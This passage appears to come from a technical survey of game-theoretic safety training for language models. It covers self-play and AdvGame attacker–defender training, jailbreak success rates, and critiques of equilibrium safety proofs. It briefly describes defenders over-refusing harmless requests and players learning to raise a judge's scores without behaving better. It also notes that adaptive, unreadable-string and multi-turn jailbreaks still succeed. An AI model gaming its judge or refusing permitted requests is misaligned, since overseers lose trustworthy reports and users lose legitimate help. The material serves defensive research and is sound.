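The attacker receives the negative of this reward, so this part of the game is zero-sum. The game includes harmless requests because otherwise the defender could win by refusing everything. The full game is not zero-sum, because both players also earn a reward for using the required format, and the attacker earns one for preserving the intent.

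Both roles learn by reinforcement learning. If player $P$ earns $R_P$ for a text of $T$ tokens, the credit for token $t$ is

$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original one, and the sum penalises drifting away from it. The algorithm standardises the credits separately for each role. It then raises the probability of tokens with positive credit and lowers that of the rest, with a limit on the size of each step.

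Sharing weights between the attacker and the defender saves memory, but training can then stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. Each update adds the two players' gradients, so the weights stop changing where the gradients cancel. For example, if raising a weight would help the attacker as much as lowering it would help the defender, the weight does not change, even though either player would gain by changing it alone.

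The most useful baseline trains only the defender, on a fixed set of attacks. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 14B. WildJailbreak is a collection of disguised prompts, and the win rate compares the quality of the model's ordinary answers with that of a stronger model's. "Chat data" means extra training on the model's own earlier answers to harmless prompts.

| Training | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | Compliance with harmless requests | Win rate |
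| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 74.2% | 95.6% | 36.9% |
| Defender only, with chat data | 50.5% | 96.9% | 35.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 97.1% | 21.0% |
| Self-play, with chat data | 37.2% | 96.3% | 38.1% |

Self-play works better than training on fixed attacks, though the chat data improves conversation at the expense of some of the safety gain. Letting the defender adapt also kept the attacker's tactics varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, whereas no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play.

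### Two models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, argue that the attacker shouldn't simply want the opposite of what the defender wants. Their method, AdvGame, uses two separate models. On a harmful request the defender should *deflect*, that is, offer safe information on a related subject. On a harmless one it should comply. With made-up scores for a harmful request, the difference looks like this:

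| Defender's answer | Defender's score | Attacker's score, zero-sum | Attacker's score, AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe deflection | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmful help | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum version, the attacker gains as much from making the defender produce gibberish as from obtaining harmful help, and gibberish is much easier to get. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The game is general-sum, like the spam games, because both players can do badly at once.

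The judge compares two answers and picks the better one, instead of giving each a score. For each request the attacker writes two prompts, and the defender answers each prompt twice. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer to prompt $x$ and $y_l$ the other, the defender minimises

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\beta m}\big),\qquad m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

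This is the logistic loss again, with $\beta m$ as the margin. The attacker minimises the same loss on a pair of its own prompts. The judge compares the two prompts by the defender's better answer to each, and a prompt that changes the intent of the request always loses to one that preserves it. Copies of the two models that use running averages of their weights generate all the text, which steadies training.

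Paulus and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 7B against fixed jailbreaks and against *adaptive* attacks, which respond to the model being tested. Their figures for Self-RedTeam come from their own evaluation and aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

| Measure | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Successful WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Successful adaptive attacks, readable text | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% |
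| Successful adaptive attacks, unreadable strings | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Compliance with harmless WildJailbreak prompts | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

On Llama 3.1 8B the gains were also large, but compliance with the harmless WildJailbreak prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, enough that users with innocent but oddly worded questions would notice more refusals.

It is tempting to credit the non-zero-sum payoffs, but the two methods differ in many other ways. AdvGame's runs had up to 48 hours on 16 processors and a judge with 32 billion parameters for Qwen. Liu and colleagues report two to four hours on four processors and a judge with 7 billion. The tests in which Paulus and colleagues remove one component at a time are more informative:

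| Version of AdvGame, Qwen2.5 7B | Successful HarmBench attacks | Successful WildJailbreak attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to jailbreak | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% |
| No running average | 19.9% | 49.5% |

HarmBench is another standard collection of attacks. An attacker that learns helps, but the pairwise judge and the running average help more. Much of the improvement therefore comes from more stable training rather than the game.

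### Games over output distributions

On paper, some of these games are easy. If a model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, its expected reward is $\sum_y\pi(y)r(y)$. This is linear in the probabilities, however complicated the network that computes them. Subtracting $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model makes the objective strictly concave, and its maximum has a formula:

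$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Paulus and colleagues use this to argue that their game has a unique equilibrium. The defender sees the prompt before answering, so it can find the best answer to each prompt separately, whatever the attacker does. The attacker faces a similar problem with one solution. However, their formula lets the defender's answer depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, while the real defender sees only the prompt. A student and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin, and the best answer depends on how often the attacker sends each version. Similarly, the correct label was undetermined where the balls overlapped in the triangle example. With finitely many prompts and answers an equilibrium still exists, but this argument doesn't show that it is unique.

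Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, study a game whose second player is not an attacker at all. A model can reach the same final answer through many chains of reasoning, and they want to control the distribution $\nu_\pi$ of final answers. For a convex function $\mathcal R$ the learner solves

$$\min_\pi\ \mathcal R(\nu_\pi)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

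This problem is provably equivalent to a min-max game between the model $\pi$ and a target distribution $q$ over answers. For a fixed $q$, the best model multiplies each reasoning chain's original probability by the probability $q$ gives its answer, then normalises. The game's objective is convex in $\pi$ and concave in $u=-\beta\log q$, though not always in $q$ itself. When the game can be played in $\pi$ and $u$, standard learning rules make the players' average moves converge to an equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps.

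The paper also states that an approximate equilibrium gives an approximate solution. However, its condition requires only that the game's value be low at the given model and $q$, and a badly chosen $q$ can make the value low for any model. Under the usual definition, where neither player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating, the model is within $2\epsilon$ of the optimum.

Alternating exact best responses can diverge even when the game is strictly convex-concave, contrary to another claim by Mohri and colleagues. Their own diversity objective, where $\mathcal R$ is minus the entropy, gives a counterexample. With $\beta=1/2$ and two answers whose original odds are 2 to 1, the optimal odds are about 1.26 to 1, but alternating best responses give odds of 2, then 1/2, 8, 1/32 and 2,048. The same failure occurred in the linear game where the players took turns, and small steps avoid it here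 too. The practical algorithms take gradient steps instead of exact best responses.

In the safety version, the learner caps the average rate of harmful answers, and a penalty rises while the rate is above the cap. The proposed algorithm uses one set of penalties for all prompts. A model could therefore meet a cap of 5% by giving harmful answers every time to 5% of the prompts, and an attacker would send only those. The language-model experiments cover mathematics and trivia, not safety.

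In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026), the adversary chooses a mixture of $p$ known data sets. The learner combines $p$ frozen models through a *gate*, which sets each model's weight on a given text. The adversary's payoff is the divergence of the mixture from the combined model. This payoff is convex in both players' variables. A convex function on the set of mixtures is largest at a corner, and each corner is a single data set. Replacing the payoff with the weighted average of the $p$ separate divergences therefore leaves the min-max value unchanged, and it makes the game convex-concave.

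Cortes and colleagues prove that the new game has a saddle point, and they bound the error of its gate on every mixture. They also prove that the average gate approaches the optimal worst-case value at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$, whether the algorithm projects onto the set of valid gates or penalises invalid ones. A corner is easy to find because there are only $p$ of them. However, the error bound covers only mixtures of existing data, and a jailbreak is usually not such a mixture.

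These results apply to optimising over probabilities directly, or over gates chosen freely for each text. Averaging the weights of two networks does not average their output probabilities, so the same objective can be nonconvex in the weights, and smooth nonconvex games can be intractable. Cortes and colleagues say that their convergence guarantees do not cover a gate computed by a deep network.

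### Does an equilibrium make the model safe?

Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of their game, the defender answers every prompt safely at equilibrium. The judge scores an unsafe answer $-1$ and a safe one at least 0, and a refusal is always safe. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender answers some prompt unsafely. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff must be $-1$. But the defender could get at least 0 by refusing everything, which contradicts the equilibrium.

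The proof assumes a fixed answer to each prompt, but language models usually draw their answers at random. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt on which the defender can earn at most 0, and the defender refuses, earning 0. On a second prompt, which the attacker never sends, the defender would give an unsafe answer worth $-1$ half the time and an excellent safe answer worth $+1$ the other half. The attacker gains nothing by switching to the second prompt, because the defender's average payoff there is also 0. This is therefore an equilibrium, even though the model can give unsafe answers.

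Liu and colleagues connect the theorem to the game they actually train by treating the extra rewards as constraints, and they say the guarantee carries over unchanged. But one of their example constraints forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the strategy the proof depends on, refusing everything. The proof then works only if some permitted defender is safe on every prompt the attacker sends, and finding one may require distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones without error.

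The guarantee also assumes that both players have found their best responses. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach, and their results fell short of one. During training, the defender's harmlessness rate against its own opponent settled near 100%, but WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against the five trained models between 21% and 54% of the time. The trained attacker was therefore not using the best attacks available. In tests by Paulus and colleagues, AdvGame's own attacker succeeded on 11.3% of requests against the Qwen defender, less than half the success rate of the unreadable strings.

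A perfect equilibrium would still be safe only by the judge's standards. If the judge overlooks some kind of harm, that harm doesn't affect either player's reward, so training doesn't reduce it. A player can also learn to raise its scores from the judge without behaving better. When Paulus and colleagues had the judge score answers one at a time, the rewards during training looked better, but successful HarmBench attacks tripled. Liu and colleagues' models also improved on tests scored by other judges, which is some evidence that the gain wasn't limited to the training judge's scores. Training with a different judge improved 8 of 11 safety measures further. These results make the improvement credible, but they don't show that any of the judges is free of error.

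Finally, the real attacker has to belong to the class of attackers in the game. Both methods train against a single readable prompt, and both teams also tested attacks outside that class. Against unreadable strings, AdvGame did no better than Self-RedTeam on Qwen and barely better on Llama, where the attack success rates were 24.4% and 25.3% respectively. Paulus and colleagues exclude such strings deliberately and suggest that a separate filter can catch them. Attacks spread over several turns of conversation are harder to filter. Liu and colleagues tested one using 50 harmful requests. After self-play training it still succeeded on 62% to 80% of them, depending on the model, compared with 76% to 88% before.
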